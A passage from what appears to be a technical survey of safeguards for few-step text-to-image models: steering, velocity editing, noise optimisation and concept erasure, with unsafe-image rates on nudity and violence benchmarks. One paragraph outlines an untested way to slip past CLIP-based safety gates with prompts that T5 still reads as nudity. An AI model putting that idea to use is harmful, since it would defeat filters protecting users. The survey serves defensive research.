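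Kim and Ghadiyaram (2025), in *Concept Steerers*, train one on the hidden states of the text encoder. For Stable Diffusion 1.4 the dictionary has 3,072 features, of which 32 may be active at a time. To remove nudity, they encode a phrase such as "naked, nude, bare", turn the active features back into a direction, and subtract a multiple of it from the prompt's embedding. After training the autoencoder once, an operator can describe a new concept in words and get a direction for it immediately. This lowered the unsafe rate on MMA-Diffusion from 96% to 6%, and on Ring-A-Bell from 88% to 7%, at a cost of 0.14 seconds per image. (The I2P result, 0.4%, is less informative because the autoencoder had trained on the I2P prompts.)

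All of these figures are for Stable Diffusion 1.4. Kim and Ghadiyaram also steered SDXL Turbo, but only to change styles, weather and object colours, and for FLUX they show example pictures. Because the method acts before sampling, using few steps shouldn't hurt it, but the T5 text encoder might, given what happened to SAFREE.

Xue and colleagues also place sparse autoencoders inside the image network, and use a scoring rule to choose which block to steer. Their system, SafeDIG, learns from six I2P categories and then adapts to the seventh, sexual content, with a small amount of new data. On FLUX.1 [dev], it lowered the share of unsafe images from 24.7% to 11.5%. But with ten images per prompt, the share of prompts that produced at least one unsafe image fell only from 54% to 38%. The published comparisons of SHIFT use one image per prompt, so they don't include a comparable figure.

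### Editing the velocity

The velocity is the last place to intervene before the sampler takes its step. *Safe Few-Step Generation via Velocity Editing* proposes a method for this called VESFlow, designed for runs with very few steps. Its aim is to replace the model's velocity with the one it would have if all its images were safe. In flow matching, the velocity depends on the slope of the log-density of noisy latents:

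v = −z / (1 − t) − [t / (1 − t)] · ∇ log p_t(z | c)

Subtracting the ordinary velocity from the safe one and applying Bayes' rule leaves a single term:

v_safe − v = −[t / (1 − t)] · ∇ log p(safe | z, c)

This is classifier guidance again, written for a velocity. An ordinary nudity classifier can't judge a noisy latent, so VESFlow applies it to the estimated finished image x̄, as STG does. With u(x̄) for the probability that this image is unsafe, the correction becomes

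Δv = [t / (1 − t)] · ∇u(x̄) / (1 − u(x̄))

and the sampler uses v + λ · Δv, where λ is an adjustable strength. Because the sampler subtracts the velocity, the latent moves towards a lower u. The gradient passes through the classifier but not through the image network, which makes VESFlow cheaper than STG, at 2.2 seconds per image against 3.2. To save more time, VESFlow runs only on prompts whose CLIP embedding is close to a list of unsafe words.

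For a sampler that takes straight steps, editing the velocity is the same operation as nudging the latent at each step, since adding Δv to the velocity shifts the next latent by −(t − s) · Δv. VESFlow presents the two as fundamentally different, but the difference is in the size of the correction, which it scales by t / (1 − t). This factor is infinite at t = 1, so VESFlow caps it at about 17 or 50, depending on the setting. With four evenly spaced steps and the lower cap, the factors are roughly 17, 3, 1 and 0.3. If the gradients were equally large, the first step would supply about 80% of the total correction.

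Experiments on FLUX.1-lite-8B with eight steps and on a four-step MeanFlow student confirm how much the first step matters. The student predicts the average velocity over each step, so it is related to the flow map. Leaving the first step uncorrected raised the Ring-A-Bell nudity rate from 27% to 58% on the eight-step model and from 15% to 27% on the student.

The table gives unsafe rates for the methods that don't change the model's weights. Nudity counts come from NudeNet and violence counts from Q16. VESFlow steers with a different detector from NudeNet, so its nudity result doesn't just come from exploiting the detector used to score it.

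| Method | 8 steps: Ring-A-Bell nudity | 8 steps: MMA-Diffusion nudity | 8 steps: Ring-A-Bell violence | 4 steps: Ring-A-Bell nudity | 4 steps: MMA-Diffusion nudity | 4 steps: Ring-A-Bell violence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 65% | 67% | 82% | 71% | 42% | 81% |
| SAFREE | 65% | 66% | 87% | 57% | 34% | 82% |
| STG | 66% | 68% | 49% | 67% | 40% | 76% |
| Safety-Guided Flow | 72% | 63% | 88% | 66% | 33% | 76% |
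| Differential Vector Erasure | 29% | 19% | 18% | 57% | 33% | 69% |
| VESFlow | 27% | 5% | 43% | 15% | 8% | 50% |

On the four-step student, VESFlow outperforms the other methods by a wide margin on every test, although half of the violence prompts still produce violent images. With ESD, which changes the model's weights, 67% of the Ring-A-Bell nudity prompts still produced nudity on the student. VESFlow's developers ran all the baselines themselves and chose settings that protected image quality, which may make some baselines look weaker than they could be.

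Safety-Guided Flow shows how a method designed for many steps can fail when there are only a few. It estimates the finished image, pushes the estimate away from unsafe content, and continues from there. The original version does this only during the first 20% of the schedule, which is less than one step in a four-step run, so according to the paper no step is corrected. When restricted to such a window, STG and Safety-Guided Flow had almost no effect on the student, so the tests above let both act throughout. SLD's warm-up causes the same problem by leaving the early steps unguided.

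The second fault is that Safety-Guided Flow adds fresh noise after every correction. Many later steps would normally smooth this noise out, but eight steps are too few to do so. The version with the most noise raised the Ring-A-Bell rate to 81%, which is worse than with no safeguard, while a version without fresh noise brought it down to 61%.

Differential Vector Erasure also acts on the velocity but doesn't use a classifier. It steers away from a concept, such as "nudity", and towards an "anchor", such as "dressed". Its developers tested it with 28 steps. It needs about three times the computation of an unguided run, probably because the network has to process the concept and the anchor as well as the prompt. With eight steps it nearly matched VESFlow on Ring-A-Bell nudity and beat it on violence, but partly by producing images that didn't match the prompt. For example, a prompt about a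 man with a gun on the subway produced an unrelated outdoor scene. On the nudity prompts, HPSv2 fell from 0.261 to 0.220, about the score of random photographs paired with the same prompts (0.218), while VESFlow's images scored 0.259. On the four-step student, even a stronger setting still produced unsafe images for 57% of the Ring-A-Bell nudity prompts.

None of these velocity methods has a published test with a single step, and VESFlow may well work poorly there. In a one-step run, its corrected output is x̄ − λ · Δv, which is the finished image plus a correction meant to change the classifier's output. No later pass of the network can turn that correction into visible content such as clothing, and small changes of this kind can fool a classifier without altering what a person sees. SHIFT acts during the network's pass, so it has a better chance of working in one step.

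### The price of steering

Stronger steering removes more and costs more. These figures are for SHIFT on schnell without the relevance gate, which makes the trade-off easier to see:

| Strength | Nudity detections on I2P | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 612 | 31.63 | 31.59 |
| 25 | 112 | 32.16 | 31.42 |
| 30 | 85 | 32.3 | 31.18 |
| 35 | 52 | 32.5 | 30.84 |

The quality losses look small because the test uses harmless captions. The losses are larger on risky prompts. When Konovalova and colleagues removed the cap on the gate, SHIFT sometimes deleted the whole person along with the nudity. SHIFT is also imprecise with small details. At the highest strength tested for small objects, it reduced the share of schnell's images containing glasses only from 93% to 52%, and it changed much of the rest of the picture.

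VESFlow depends on its prompt filter in a similar way. With the filter off and the higher cap, a strong setting worsened the student's FID on ordinary captions from 60 to 76, but FID stayed at 60 with the filter on. However, a stricter threshold lets unsafe prompts through uncorrected. Raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.5 increased the eight-step model's Ring-A-Bell nudity rate from 27% to 54%.

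Each new concept also needs preparation. A SHIFT direction built from 135 prompt pairs takes about 16 minutes on an A100 and 243 MB of storage, mostly for the classifiers, so the seven I2P categories need nearly two hours and 1.7 GB. Konovalova and colleagues report 48 minutes per concept for EraseAnything, about three times as long. VESFlow instead needs a separate image classifier for each concept. Its developers found no suitable open detector for violence and had to train their own. Hate symbols or a particular living person would presumably also need a custom classifier.

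The largest gap in the evidence is how well these methods withstand determined users. Nobody optimised the Ring-A-Bell and MMA-Diffusion prompts against them, and Konovalova and colleagues state that they tested no attacks designed to defeat SHIFT. An obvious attack would be to search for a prompt that T5 still encodes as nudity but CLIP scores as unrelated, since SHIFT's gate and VESFlow's filter both use CLIP to determine whether to intervene. For a single concept, an operator can remove SHIFT's gate and accept a slightly higher FID, but with several concepts at once, the gates are needed to keep the directions from interfering with each other.

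## The case for optimising the noise with a safety reward

Safe Text embedding Guidance (STG) and VESFlow are both forms of reward guidance, which corrects sampling with the gradient of an image score. The score can come from a nudity classifier, a model of human preferences or, as in *Modular Energy Steering for Safe Text-to-Image Generation with Foundation Models* (2026), frozen general-purpose models. Ordinary reward guidance applies these corrections between sampling steps, so it seems a poor fit for a model that takes one to four. Some researchers see the small number of steps as an advantage, because a one-step model turns noise into a finished image in a single differentiable pass. An operator can score that image, adjust the starting noise, and repeat as often as time allows.

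### One correction per step

At each noise level t, the basic version of reward guidance works as follows:

1. Estimate the finished image from the current latent: x̄ = z − t · v(z, c, t).
2. Compute the score r(x̄), where higher means safer.
3. Move the latent a little way up the gradient: z ← z + ρ · ∇_z r(x̄).
4. Take the normal sampling step and start again.

By the chain rule, the gradient in step 3 is

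∇_z r(x̄) = (I − t · ∇v)ᵀ · ∇r(x̄)

where ∇v contains the derivatives of the velocity with respect to the latent. Computing it means passing the gradient back through the image network. Cheaper methods leave out the bracket and use ∇r(x̄) alone.

Na and colleagues use the same estimate in STG because a safety classifier can't judge a noisy latent. But the estimate is blurriest at high noise levels, where corrections matter most.

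A long sampling run lets a safeguard wait for a clearer estimate of the final image. T2S2, the system in *Test-Time Scaling for Safe Text-Guided Image Generation via Intermediate Clean Estimates* (Sakurai, Yan and Xu, 2026), uses CLIP to compare each estimate with a list of prohibited concepts. At the first match, it adjusts the text embedding by gradient steps and restarts from the original noise. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, its stronger setting lowered the unsafe rate on Ring-A-Bell from 54% to 6%. Intervening at the first match also gave a better trade-off than intervening at a fixed step.

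A four-step run leaves little time to wait and allows only four corrections, compared with 50 in a 50-step run. Making each correction twelve times larger doesn't replace the missing ones, because a gradient is only reliable close to the point where the method computed it. STG's small effect on the four-step student is consistent with this explanation. A one-step run is worse still, because no later pass follows the correction.

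### ReNO

Eyring, Karthik and colleagues (2024), in *ReNO*, avoid the limit by optimising the noise before sampling. Write G(ε, c) for the image that a one-step model draws from noise ε and prompt c. ReNO leaves the model's weights alone and searches for noise that gives a high-scoring image:

ε ← ε + η · ∇_ε [K(ε) + Σ λ_i · R_i(G(ε, c), c)]

Each R_i is a reward with weight λ_i, and η is the step size. The regulariser K keeps the noise at a plausible length:

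K(ε) = (d − 1) · log‖ε‖ − ‖ε‖² / 2

Here d is the number of values in the noise. Up to a constant, K is the log-probability that Gaussian noise has length ‖ε‖, and it peaks where ‖ε‖² = d − 1. SDXL Turbo's latent has 64 × 64 × 4 = 16,384 values, so the length of the noise should stay near 128.

ReNO repeats this update 50 times, with momentum and a cap on the gradient's size, and keeps the highest-scoring image. This takes 20 to 50 seconds on an A100 GPU, depending on the model. SDXL Turbo and FLUX.1 [schnell] both take about 30 seconds, but schnell needs 50 GB of memory and SDXL Turbo 21 GB.

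Few-step distillation is an advantage when optimising the noise. Earlier methods ran the same search on many-step models, where the gradient has to pass back through every step and can explode or vanish. One of them, DOODL, took 20 minutes per image on 50-step Stable Diffusion 2.1. With the same CLIP reward on the one-step SD-Turbo, ReNO took 10 seconds and used a quarter of the memory. It raised the CLIP score by 0.12, compared with 0.03 for DOODL.

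ReNO's main experiments combined four rewards for image quality and fit to the prompt. GenEval uses an object detector to check whether images generated from about 550 prompts contain the right objects. On this benchmark, ReNO raised SDXL Turbo's score from 0.54 to 0.65 and schnell's from 0.64 to 0.72, above the 0.68 of FLUX.1 [dev]. The detector is separate from the rewards, so these gains are real improvements in the images, though they concern objects, colours and counts rather than safety.

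### The safety test on SDXL Turbo

In *Controlling Latent Diffusion Using Latent CLIP*, Becker, Wendler and colleagues (2025) ran ReNO with a safety reward. Ordinary CLIP scores pixels, so every iteration has to decode the latent into an image first. They trained Latent-CLIP to score latents directly, which cut the time per image by about a fifth and removed the need to render unsafe images during the search.

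Their reward is

R = 1 − CLIPScore(z, N)

where z is the finished latent and N is a sentence that lists harmful content, including hate, violence, nudity, drug use and weapons. The reward rises as the image becomes less like the sentence. For each I2P prompt, SDXL Turbo drew an image in one step and ReNO then made 50 updates. An image counted as inappropriate if Q16 or NudeNet flagged it.

| I2P category | No optimisation | Ordinary CLIP reward | Latent-CLIP reward |
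|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 48% | 26% | 24% |
| Harassment | 29% | 17% | 15% |
| Violence | 30% | 21% | 16% |
| Self-harm | 38% | 22% | 18% |
| Sexual | 17% | 10% | 10% |
| Shocking | 44% | 29% | 23% |
| Illegal activity | 32% | 16% | 12% |
| All | 32% | 19% | 16% |

The share of inappropriate images halved. The CLIP score, which measures how well images match the prompt, fell from 0.37 to 0.34, and a separate score for visual appeal hardly changed.

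Becker and colleagues also list Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD) at 13% and conclude that their general-purpose method comes close to a specialised one. That comparison is doubtful because the 13% probably comes from SLD's original test. It equals the original result for SLD's Strong preset on Stable Diffusion 1.4, and the table gives no quality scores for SLD. The preset's warm-up would also have kept SLD from acting in a one-step run. If the figure does come from the original test, SLD removed two-thirds of the inappropriate images from a 50-step model, while noise optimisation removed half from a one-step model.

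A second test used prompts that lead to nudity without asking for it. SDXL Turbo produced explicit images for "Asian body" 75% of the time and for "Japanese body" 65% of the time. With a reward that named only sexual content and nudity, the larger Latent-CLIP model lowered these rates to 10% and 19%. The reduction for I2P's sexual prompts was much smaller, from 17% to 10%. The shorter reward description may have given a clearer gradient, and some I2P prompts may leave few safe images to find.

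That second explanation points to the method's main limit, which is that changing the noise only selects among the pictures the model can draw for a given prompt. If a user asks explicitly for nudity, nearly all of those pictures may be unsafe. Becker and colleagues didn't test Ring-A-Bell or any other adversarial set. T2S2 avoids this limit by changing the text embedding. Each restart would take only one pass on a one-step model, but Sakurai and colleagues tested T2S2 only on ordinary many-step models.

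### Looking ahead with a flow map

ReNO can correct only the starting noise, but a sampler with a flow map can also make accurate corrections during sampling. An ordinary model's estimate x̄ of the final image is blurry because it follows the current velocity in a straight line. A flow map has learned where the curved path ends, so its estimate is sharp and close to the image that sampling would produce from the current point.

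In *Test-time Scaling of Diffusions with Flow Maps*, Sabour, Albergo and colleagues (2025) measured the difference on UniGenBench++, a benchmark of 600 prompts. Their method, Flow Map Trajectory Tilting (FMTT), generates many candidate images at once, nudges each along the reward gradient, and repeatedly drops weak candidates and duplicates strong ones.

| Method on FLUX.1 [dev] or its flow map | Passes per prompt | Score |
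|---|---|---|
| Draw many images and keep the best | 11,520 | 73.8% |
| FMTT with the ordinary blurry estimate | 11,520 | 72.9% |
| FMTT with a one-step flow-map look-ahead | 3,840 | 74.9% |

Following the gradient with the blurry estimate was no better than drawing images at random and choosing among them. FMTT, which used the flow map instead, did better than both with a third of the computation.

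Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How to Guide Your Flow*, need only a single candidate for most of the run. They ask for the smallest push along the sampling path that gives the highest reward, and minimise the total squared push, divided by 2λ, minus the final reward. When λ is small, the best push at noise level t is approximately

u = λ · (∇X_t)ᵀ · ∇r(X_t(z))

where X_t(z) is the finished image that the flow map predicts from latent z, and ∇X_t contains its derivatives. Replacing the flow map with one long step of an ordinary model gives standard reward guidance. Applying the push only at pure noise gives ReNO. Their method, Flow Map Reward Guidance (FMRG), alternates jumps along the path with pushes of this kind.

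The comparison of the methods on GenEval used the same flow map of FLUX.1 [dev] and the same four rewards as ReNO, and ran on an H100 processor.

| Method | Passes | GenEval score | Seconds per image | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReNO | 58 | 0.716 | 21.9 | 48 GB |
| Best of 32 images | 128 | 0.758 | 13.1 | 36 GB |
| FMTT | 1,400 | 0.771 | 337.5 | 74 GB |
| FMRG | 20 | 0.770 | 5.5 | 48 GB |
| FMRG | 100 | 0.800 | 24.8 | 48 GB |

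FMRG matches FMTT in about a sixtieth of the time. A version that doesn't pass the gradient back through the network uses less compute and can restore damaged images in as few as three passes, but with the learned rewards it reached only 0.766 at 100 passes. Huang and colleagues explain that passing the gradient through the flow map filters out changes that would make the image unrealistic. Guidance from a neural safety classifier would probably need this filtering too.

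Flow maps for large models are still scarce, but training one takes little compute. Sabour and colleagues trained theirs in about four hours on eight A100s. They also found that FLUX.1 [schnell] works better as a look-ahead than the blurry estimate, so an existing few-step model may be good enough. Neither flow-map paper tests unsafe content, so the case for using these methods as safeguards rests on how well they optimise other rewards.

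### Spending the time that distillation saved

Noise optimisation with Latent-CLIP makes SDXL Turbo take 75 times as long per image, about 9 seconds instead of 0.12. Eyring and colleagues report that 50-step SDXL takes about 7 seconds. An operator who optimised every image might therefore be better off running the undistilled model, which accepts a negative prompt.

Optimisation adds less time on average if the operator applies it only to the images that need it. A one-step model produces its first image almost immediately, so a classifier can check it before the search begins. If 2% of requests needed the full 9 seconds, the average time per request would be about 0.3 seconds. Sakurai and colleagues confirmed on Stable Diffusion 1.4 that a safeguard can work this way. As they raised the limit on T2S2's optimisation, the median time rose from 1.9 to 7.1 seconds on adversarial prompts but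 stayed at 1.8 to 1.9 seconds on harmless ones. Another way to avoid the extra time per image is to train the reward into the weights, as *SafeDiffusion-R1* (2026) does.

Operators who change models may also have to retrain Latent-CLIP, because it works only with the latent format of SDXL and its relatives. FLUX uses a different format and would need a new Latent-CLIP. Training the larger version took about four days on 256 A100s. Ordinary CLIP needs no retraining and did nearly as well on I2P (19% against Latent-CLIP's 16%), taking about 12 seconds per image.

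### High scores without safe images

A search that runs for 50 iterations against a classifier may find the classifier's mistakes instead of safe pictures. *Moment- and Power-Spectrum-Based Gaussianity Regularization for Text-to-Image Models* (Hwang, Kim and Sung, 2025) demonstrated this problem on one-step FLUX with a reward for beauty. Without a regulariser, the beauty score kept rising while the HPSv2 and ImageReward scores, which were not being optimised, fell and the pictures developed cartoon-like artefacts. A safety score could similarly rise while a person still sees nudity in the pictures.

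Changing only the noise offers some protection, because the frozen model still generates the image. Eyring and colleagues argue that its outputs should stay realistic as long as the noise resembles ordinary noise. They also combine rewards so that the search can't exploit the flaws of just one. On SD-Turbo, optimising CLIP alone lowered a separate aesthetic score from 5.65 to 5.48, while optimising all four rewards together raised it to 5.70. For safety, an operator could optimise against two detectors and check the results with a third. The I2P test partly did this by checking with Q16 and NudeNet, which weren't part of the reward, but Q16 is built on CLIP and may share some of CLIP's weaknesses.

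Stopping early also helps. In Huang and colleagues' tests, ReNO peaked at around 50 iterations and then got worse. FMRG scored 0.800 when it guided only the first quarter of the path and 0.779 when it guided all of it.

ReNO's regulariser only weakly ensures that the noise still looks like noise, because it constrains only the length of the noise vector. A checkerboard of +1s and −1s has almost exactly the right length but no randomness. Hwang and colleagues applied several regularisers to a checkerboard pattern. With the length penalty, the pattern was still clearly visible after 10,000 iterations and showed up in the generated image.

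The first part of their replacement regulariser pushes the mean of the noise values towards 0 and the mean of their squares towards 1. The second part shuffles the values, splits them into frequencies with a Fourier transform, and pushes the average strength of random groups of 16 frequencies towards the level expected of Gaussian noise. This penalises regular patterns, which concentrate their strength in a few frequencies. The new regulariser removed the checkerboard, and in the beauty test it gave the highest scores on the target reward and both held-out rewards. It adds little computation to each iteration, but the full experiments ran for 500 iterations, at about two minutes per hundred. Hwang and colleagues caution that a low penalty doesn't prove that the noise is Gaussian.

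### Drawing several images and keeping the safest

An operator with a safety score can use it without gradients by drawing several images from different noise and returning the one that scores safest. One-step models are fast enough to do this. If a prompt gives an unsafe image with probability p, the chance that N independent draws are all unsafe is p^N.

For "Asian body", p is 0.75, so the chance that all eight of eight draws are unsafe is 0.75⁸, or about 0.10. Eight draws would match the result of 50 optimisation steps, provided the scorer can recognise a safe image. On SDXL Turbo they would take about one second instead of nine. For "Japanese body", four draws would give 18%, against 19% for optimisation. Becker and colleagues don't include this baseline, and it makes their most striking result look much less impressive. The same calculation isn't possible for I2P, because the overall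 rate of 32% mixes prompts that are nearly always safe with prompts that are nearly always unsafe.

Drawing many images and keeping the best also scored higher than ReNO on GenEval. In Huang and colleagues' comparison, the best of 32 images beat ReNO and took 40% less time. Sabour and colleagues measured 0.73 for the best of many images with 128 passes and 0.71 for ReNO with 1,280. On UniGenBench++, the same method with schnell gave the highest score, ahead of FMTT.

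Redrawing fails when safe images are rare. If a prompt gives an unsafe image 99% of the time, 32 draws are all unsafe in 72% of cases, whereas a gradient could in principle lead to the rare safe ones. Sabour and colleagues give examples from other tasks, such as a clock that shows exactly 4:45, where FMTT succeeded and choosing among ordinary samples did not. Few-step models may run into this problem more often because their images vary less, so a prompt that gives one unsafe image is likely to give another. Eyring and colleagues compared images from 50 seeds for the same prompt and found an average similarity of 0.84 for SDXL Turbo and 0.70 for 50-step SDXL.

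## The case for removing unsafe concepts from the weights

Negative prompts, steering and noise optimisation all run alongside the model, so anyone who downloads open weights can leave them out. *GEM* (Grebe, Braun and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the reason researchers now edit the weights instead.

Concept erasure builds the safeguard into the weights that users receive. It adds no sampling time, which matters for a model that generates an image in under a second. The case for erasure is strongest for new releases. The original FLUX.1 [schnell] is already public, so an erased copy protects only those who choose to use it. A developer who trains the erasure as a LoRA must merge it into the weights before release, because users can remove a separate file.

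### A negative prompt trained into the weights

Many erasure methods build on Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), which dates from 2023. ESD fine-tunes the model against a frozen copy of itself. Write v* for the frozen copy's prediction, c for the concept to erase, and η for the strength of the erasure. The frozen copy supplies a target:

target = v*(z, ∅, t) − η · [v*(z, c, t) − v*(z, ∅, t)]

and training minimises the squared distance between the edited model's prediction and that target:

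L_ESD = ‖v(z, c, t) − target‖²

Collecting terms in the target gives the empty prompt weight 1 + η and the concept c weight −η. Ordinary CFG gives the same weights when the user's prompt is empty, the negative prompt is c and the guidance scale is 1 + η. ESD therefore computes the effect of a negative prompt during training and teaches the model to reproduce it in one pass, so the safeguard needs neither a second pass nor a guidance scale above 1 at sampling time.

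In the beach example, the empty prompt gives (0, 0) and "nudity" gives (0, 1). With η = 1, the target is (0, −1), so the edited model responds to "nudity" by moving away from it. The loss doesn't include the prompt "a woman on a beach". That prompt becomes safer only if the change spreads far enough through the shared weights, and the same spread can degrade images from harmless prompts.

Grebe and colleagues point out two weaknesses of ESD. It runs the sampler part of the way at each training step to get a noisy latent, and it tends to erase more than it should.

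### EraseAnything and UCE

EraseAnything adapts ESD to FLUX and other flow-matching transformers by training a LoRA. *EraseAnything++* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a later extension by the same group, describes the three main components of that training. The first is a loss modelled on ESD's, the second penalises attention to the words that name the concept, and the third is a contrastive loss that keeps the model from confusing the erased concept with unrelated ones. Choosing those unrelated concepts is harder with T5 than with CLIP because similarity between T5 embeddings is a poor guide, so Fan and colleagues use a language model to pick them.

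Unified Concept Editing (UCE) solves directly for new weights, without gradient training. It edits the layers that pass text to the image network so that an unwanted phrase has the effect of a safe one. In U-Net models, those are the cross-attention layers. For FLUX and SD3.5, Ziv and Sharif instead edit the first layers that process the text encoder's output. The T5 text encoder may limit what an edit tied to particular phrases can catch, as it seems to for SAFREE.

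### Before distillation, after it, or by transfer

A developer of a few-step model can apply erasure at three points:

| Point of erasure | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Erase the teacher, then distil it | The teacher's weights and a new distillation run for each erased concept |
| Erase the finished student | Only the released student |
| Train an erasure LoRA on the teacher and load it onto the student | The teacher's weights, a shared architecture and a LoRA-based method |

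Erasing concepts from the finished student is the only option for FLUX.1 [schnell], because its teacher is undisclosed. Ziv and Sharif tested this approach with all three methods, after searching for the settings that best balanced erasure and image quality. The table shows the share of images from NSFW-1k prompts in which NudeNet still detected nudity. The figures in brackets are reductions from the same model's rate before erasure.

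| Method | SD3.5 Large | SD3.5 Turbo | FLUX.1 [dev] | FLUX SCFM | FLUX.1 [schnell] |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 8.2% (66%) | 15.0% (53%) | 5.7% (78%) | 8.4% (74%) | 17.9% (24%) |
| EraseAnything | 14.8% (39%) | 29.9% (7%) | 8.2% (68%) | 16.3% (50%) | 16.1% (32%) |
| UCE | 18.5% (24%) | 22.5% (30%) | 21.1% (18%) | 27.8% (15%) | 18.2% (22%) |

Each student stays less safe than its teacher under every method, partly because the students were less safe before any erasure. The size of the reduction, however, depends on the method. EraseAnything works much less well on the students than on their teachers and is nearly useless on Turbo. ESD is only slightly less effective on FLUX SCFM, the most lightly distilled of the three students, than on its teacher. UCE removes a larger share on Turbo than on SD3.5 Large, although it removes little on any model.

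Ziv and Sharif compared the three points of erasure using EraseAnything, because the transfer needs a LoRA. None made the student as safe as the erased teacher. The transferred LoRA came closest, which suggests that a concept can be erased from few-step models and that the difficulty comes from training the erasure on the student. The evidence is thin, since it covers one erasure method and two students, and SD3.5 Turbo has no result for erasing before distillation because ADD training took too many resources to repeat.

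Distillation evidently loses some of the benefit of erasing unsafe concepts from the teacher first, although that seems the cleanest approach. Explicit training pictures are an unlikely cause, since Ziv and Sharif filtered the images for their FLUX student by an unsafe-content score. The compute needed for distillation depends on the method. Patel, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Preference-driven Unlearning in Few-step Distilled Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, cite 32 GPU-hours for a latent consistency model and about 2,600 GPU-hours (36 hours on 72 GPUs) for an improved form of DMD. A developer would have to repeat the distillation for every new concept.

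### DICE

Ziv and Sharif therefore designed an erasure method for finished students, Distillation-Integrated Concept Erasure (DICE). They attribute the failures above to two properties of heavily distilled students: small changes to the latent or the weights alter the prediction too much, and the concept direction that ESD relies on is distorted. Both problems are worst at high noise levels. DICE keeps the ESD loss but changes the latents it trains on and adds two more terms:

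L_DICE = L_ESD + λ₁ · L_attn + λ₂ · L_gen

- L_ESD is the loss above, with η = 1 and the frozen student as the reference.
- L_attn comes from EraseAnything. It adds up how much attention all the text and image tokens pay to the concept's own token, such as "nude", and training pushes that total down. It gives DICE a second erasure signal that doesn't depend on the distorted direction.
- L_gen = ‖v(z, c, t) − v*(z, c, t)‖² keeps the edited student's prediction near the frozen student's.

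The last term, L_gen, replaces the usual method of preserving a flow-matching model, continued training on the velocity x₁ − x₀. A few-step student no longer predicts that velocity exactly, so the usual loss would immediately pull the weights away from their distilled state. L_gen starts at zero and takes effect only once the other two terms have changed the model.

In the published equations, L_gen uses the same concept prompt as L_ESD, so the two terms compete. Write δ for v*(z, c, t) − v*(z, ∅, t), the change that the concept makes to the frozen student's prediction. Without the attention term, the prediction that minimises the sum is

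v*(z, c, t) − [(1 + η) / (1 + λ₂)] · δ

With η = 1 and λ₂ = 1, this equals the prediction for the empty prompt. In the beach example, "nudity" would then give (0, 0) instead of ESD's (0, −1). Part of L_gen's effect is therefore to limit the erasure, and it protects harmless prompts only indirectly.

DICE builds its training latents in three steps:

1. The frozen student draws a clean image x₀ from the concept prompt.
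2. DICE picks a noise level t at random, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely.
3. It mixes the image with fresh noise in that proportion, which puts the latent on the straight line used in flow-matching training.

ESD and its relatives stop the model's own sampler partway. A four-step sampler can be stopped at only a few noise levels, most of them high, and a one-step sampler always starts from pure noise. Re-noising on the straight path instead spreads training over all noise levels, so it doesn't concentrate where the student is most fragile.

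Training updates only a LoRA on the joint-attention layers of both the text and image streams. One run takes 100 steps, or about five minutes on an H100.

### What DICE removes and what it costs

For each model, the next table compares DICE with the earlier method that had the lowest NudeNet rate. The earlier methods include SPEED, a refinement of UCE that removed less than UCE did on all three students. "Any of five" is the share of prompts for which NudeNet flagged at least one of five images. SD-Checker, the second detector, is the CLIP-based filter that came with early versions of Stable Diffusion.

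| Model | Method | NudeNet | NudeNet, any of five | SD-Checker | HPSv2, 1 step | HPSv2, 4 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD3.5 Turbo | None | 32.3% | 58.7% | 66.5% | 0.2551 | 0.2874 |
| SD3.5 Turbo | ESD | 15.0% | 37.0% | 56.9% | 0.2467 | 0.2845 |
| SD3.5 Turbo | DICE | 3.2% | 12.3% | 43.1% | 0.2425 | 0.2830 |
| FLUX.1 [schnell] | None | 23.5% | 51.9% | 56.2% | 0.2886 | 0.2909 |
| FLUX.1 [schnell] | EraseAnything | 16.1% | 41.5% | 52.6% | 0.2859 | 0.2889 |
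| FLUX.1 [schnell] | DICE | 4.6% | 17.0% | 26.9% | 0.2838 | 0.2887 |
| FLUX SCFM | None | 32.8% | 63.9% | 70.7% | 0.2202 | 0.2781 |
| FLUX SCFM | ESD | 8.4% | 25.9% | 46.3% | 0.2184 | 0.2784 |
| FLUX SCFM | DICE | 5.3% | 18.9% | 42.2% | 0.2194 | 0.2774 |

DICE removes 90% of the unsafe images on Turbo and about 80% on schnell, as counted by NudeNet. The quality loss at four steps is small. On Turbo it is 0.0044, slightly more than the 0.0031 gap between Turbo and SD3.5 Large. At one step, Turbo's loss is nearly three times as large. Schnell's FID on COCO captions improved from 18.6 to 16.3, while its CLIP score fell from 0.266 to 0.263.

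DICE's lead shrinks on the milder I2P prompts. DICE lowered NudeNet's detection rate from 4.3% to 1.3% on schnell and from 4.5% to 1.2% on Turbo. On FLUX SCFM, ESD did slightly better than DICE on both detectors. Prompts optimised to defeat erasure still succeed against DICE far more often than ordinary prompts.

For violence, Ziv and Sharif used a set of risky prompts called T2I-RiskyPrompt and the Q16 classifier. DICE again had the lowest rates, but it left many violent images:

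| Model | No erasure | EraseAnything | DICE | HPSv2 before and after DICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD3.5 Turbo | 56.4% | 43.2% | 22.2% | 0.2874 → 0.2746 |
| FLUX.1 [schnell] | 59.7% | 35.6% | 31.7% | 0.2909 → 0.2872 |
| FLUX SCFM | 59.7% | 50.5% | 37.8% | 0.2781 → 0.2760 |

EraseAnything was the best of the earlier methods here on all three models, and DICE improves on it by only four percentage points on schnell. Removing violence from Turbo also reduces image quality much more than removing nudity did.

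Ziv and Sharif then replaced the two new components one at a time. In one version, they took the latents from the model's own sampler. In the other, they used the usual flow-matching loss instead of L_gen.

| Model | Version | NudeNet | SD-Checker | HPSv2, 4 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD3.5 Turbo | Full DICE | 3.2% | 43.1% | 0.2830 |
| SD3.5 Turbo | Sampler's own latents | 2.7% | 23.4% | 0.2652 |
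| SD3.5 Turbo | Flow-matching loss | 12.5% | 52.7% | 0.2772 |
| FLUX.1 [schnell] | Full DICE | 4.6% | 26.9% | 0.2887 |
| FLUX.1 [schnell] | Sampler's own latents | 8.0% | 27.9% | 0.2794 |
| FLUX.1 [schnell] | Flow-matching loss | 10.3% | 38.5% | 0.2884 |
| FLUX SCFM | Full DICE | 5.3% | 42.2% | 0.2774 |
| FLUX SCFM | Sampler's own latents | 1.3% | 17.4% | 0.2650 |
| FLUX SCFM | Flow-matching loss | 6.0% | 45.3% | 0.2753 |

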